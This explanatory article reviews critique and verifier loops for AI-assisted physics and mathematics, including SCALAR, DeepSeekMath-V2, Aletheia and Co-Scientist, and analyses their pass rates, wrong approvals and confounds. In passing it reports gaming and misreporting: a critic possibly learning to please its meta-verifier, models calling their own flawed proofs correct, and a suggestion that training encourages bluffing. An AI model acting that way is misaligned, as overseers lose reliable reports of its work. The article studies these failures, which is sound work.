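*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop called SCALAR on three textbook exercises, two from quantum field theory and one from string theory. The proposer writes a solution and the critic comments on it. The critic can see a reference solution but is told not to reveal it. A separate judge also has the reference and scores each attempt out of 100, with half the points for correctness. The loop ends when an attempt passes, when the score stops improving, or after four rounds.

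The table shows the percentage of runs that reached a passing solution, with 300 runs for each figure and QwQ-32B as the judge.

| Proposer and critic | Field strength at a distance | Particle lifetime | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69.0 | 54.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B | 64.7 | 90.7 | 41.7 |

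Final solutions scored higher than first attempts with all three pairs. The 70B model's average rose from 67.3 to 80.7 points. But the final solutions had a larger budget, with up to four attempts plus critiques compared with a single attempt. The judge also used the reference to decide when to stop, and with that kind of verifier, fresh attempts without critiques would have raised the pass rate too.

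The critic could see the solution, which further limits the result. Niarchos and colleagues compare the arrangement to supervised tutoring and do not claim that it shows how a loop would perform on an open problem. They also note that the models may have seen these published exercises in training.

Even with this help, the loop stalled on the string theory problem. Once a DeepSeek solution scored about 63 points, another critique didn't raise the score on average, regardless of the size of the model that wrote the critique. Haiku's pass rate on this problem also depended heavily on the judge. It was 31% with QwQ-32B but only about 1% with Sonnet.

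When Haiku was the proposer, critics that gave gentle suggestions, teaching questions or neutral instructions led to higher average scores than strict or adversarial critics, although the differences in pass rates could be due to chance. With the DeepSeek proposers, all the differences between critics' tones could be due to chance. Harsh feedback wasn't reliably best with any proposer-critic pair. Telling the 70B proposer to act as an expert, a novice or a sceptic made no measurable difference.

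### Checking the checker

A critic for open problems has to work without a reference solution. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one to judge contest proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic lists the faults it finds and predicts the score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the critic's, its reward is

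1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a critic that gives a bad proof the right low score earns full marks even if it invented the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of this rise may reflect the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly, since the same meta-verifier supplied the ratings used in training.

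The proposer also learns to criticise itself. Before this training, when the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. Its new reward, leaving out a condition about format, is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own critique)

A proposer that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it correctly identifies the proof's faults, it earns 0.24. If it writes a sound proof and recognises it as sound, it earns 1.

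For the hardest problems, the trained proposer plays every role in a large search:

1. It writes 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferring those that found a fault.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs.
4. The cycle repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

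Voting is also used here, but to decide whether a proof is sound, and all 64 checks must agree that it is. If each check independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault, all 64 will miss it only about 4% of the time, but they will always miss a fault that the model can't recognise.

Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These are impressive results for a critic without a reference, but they don't show how much the critiques helped and how much came from making hundreds of attempts. Shao and colleagues also found that proofs improved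 as they allowed the model more attempts in a row, up to eight, but the model's own critic scored those proofs.

### Open problems and wrong approvals

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia uses a similar loop on research mathematics. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser makes corrections. All three consist of calls to a Gemini model. A solution that the verifier marks correct becomes the final output, while one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). If the attempts run out before the verifier approves a solution, the agent can report that it failed.

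Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that the model found more flaws when it checked a finished solution without the thinking behind it. They suggest that the earlier thinking may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, or that training encourages models to bluff.

In December 2025, Aletheia attempted 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 solutions, of which mathematicians could conclusively grade 200. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and were often trivial. Only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question. Aletheia had found five of those in the existing literature and rediscovered four more, and the other four were new solutions to all or part of a problem.

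A verifier can produce this many wrong approvals without being especially bad. Suppose 5% of a proposer's solutions are right, and the verifier approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it approves 45 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the approved solutions are right. A critic does most harm by objecting to good answers when the proposer is usually right, but on open problems the proposer is usually wrong, so how often the critic approves bad answers matters more.

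A newer version did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran the agent with two base models. Each run returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six solutions correct in one run and five in the other, with each problem solved in at least one run. Two of seven experts rejected the better solution to one problem.

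In one of the failures, a local fault survived several checks. The proof relied on the claim that a shape must have an even Euler characteristic (a number that describes its overall structure) if it has a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed. This step needs an assumption about finiteness that the proof didn't justify. Aletheia's verifier approved the proof anyway. In a further review, Gemini Deep Think rated the proof fixable and produced a revised version, which the experts still judged critically flawed.

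*QED* (2026) separates the prover from the verifier because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. In one test with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but with so few acceptances, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 16%. The 17 acceptances also can't be used to estimate how many good proofs the verifier rejected. Different problems and newer models may explain much of the contrast with Aletheia's Erdős results.

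### Does the critic account for the results?

The best evidence comes from 30 olympiad-level problems, on which Aletheia scored 93% without tools. Gemini Deep Think, running on the same base model, scored lower at every amount of computation Feng and colleagues tried, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. Deep Think explores many ideas in parallel, so this comes fairly close to comparing critique with more attempts. However, the researchers couldn't control Aletheia's computation precisely.

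The researchers also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers selected the problems from its successes, and even Aletheia might not solve all 13 again. For five of the problems, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature, and Deep Think failed on four of these. It solved seven of the other eight. Aletheia's advantage may therefore come more from its training in web search than from its verifier.

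Deep Think and Aletheia used similar amounts of computation on questions from five research papers. Deep Think matched Aletheia's contribution to two of the papers, obtained a weaker but satisfactory result for a third, and failed on the main question from each of the other two.

Other teams have built similar loops. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one that let Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 solve five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, far more than they solved without it.

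### When a proof checker has the last word

DeepSeekMath-V2 and Aletheia both stop when a language model approves the proof. A formal proof checker such as Lean is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improving systems by reliability, with formal checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. In their survey, systems with more reliable signals also improved more.

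The difference matters most for long proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store established claims as they work on a problem. A claim is stored if a language model approves it, without a formal check. One wrong approval could therefore undermine every later argument that uses the claim.

A formal check would have exposed the gap in the argument about the Euler characteristic. It might not have caught the 50 Erdős solutions that answered an unintended question, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. A formal check also doesn't show how the proof was found, so a computer-checked proof by an AI system isn't evidence that its developers used a critique loop.

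Early in 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that formal systems could not yet even express the questions of interest in most areas of current research. *Turing Agent*, from November, is an attempt to bring formal verification to research mathematics.

### Ranking hypotheses by debate

Outside mathematics, a hypothesis usually can't be proved from a text alone, so a critic can only help decide which ones deserve an experiment. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system for this purpose, built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents work on it:

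- The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
- The Reflection agent reviews them. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, checks each one separately, and decides whether a wrong assumption is fundamental or repairable.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. It holds a debate of several turns for the leading ones and a single-turn comparison for the rest.
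- The Evolution agent revises or combines the leading hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament too.
- The Meta-review agent looks for recurring problems and adds its advice to the other agents' prompts.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, and its rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating *a* should beat one with rating *b* with probability

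1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A rating lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 76% of the time. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem with voting because it doesn't require hypotheses to match. But the ratings are only relative, so a set of poor hypotheses still has a top-rated one.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computation. Because Gemini decides the matches, this shows that later hypotheses were better at winning its debates, not necessarily that they were better science. Gottweis and colleagues also report that the debate prompt improved the ranking and made it depend less on which hypothesis the agent read first. Giving the Reflection agent a search tool helped prevent hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

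Human experts provided weaker support. They ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. With only 11 goals, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Laboratory experiments are a better test because their results don't depend on a model's judgement. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. When the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer, the specialists chose three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. In another project, drugs aimed at two of three suggested targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

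The success rates can't show how much the debates contributed, because Gemini might have suggested the same drugs in a single answer and because the specialists chose which ones to test. The successes were also at an early stage. KIRA6 inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected non-leukaemia cells, but two other types needed a higher dose than the non-leukaemia cells did. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment, which would require a new trial.
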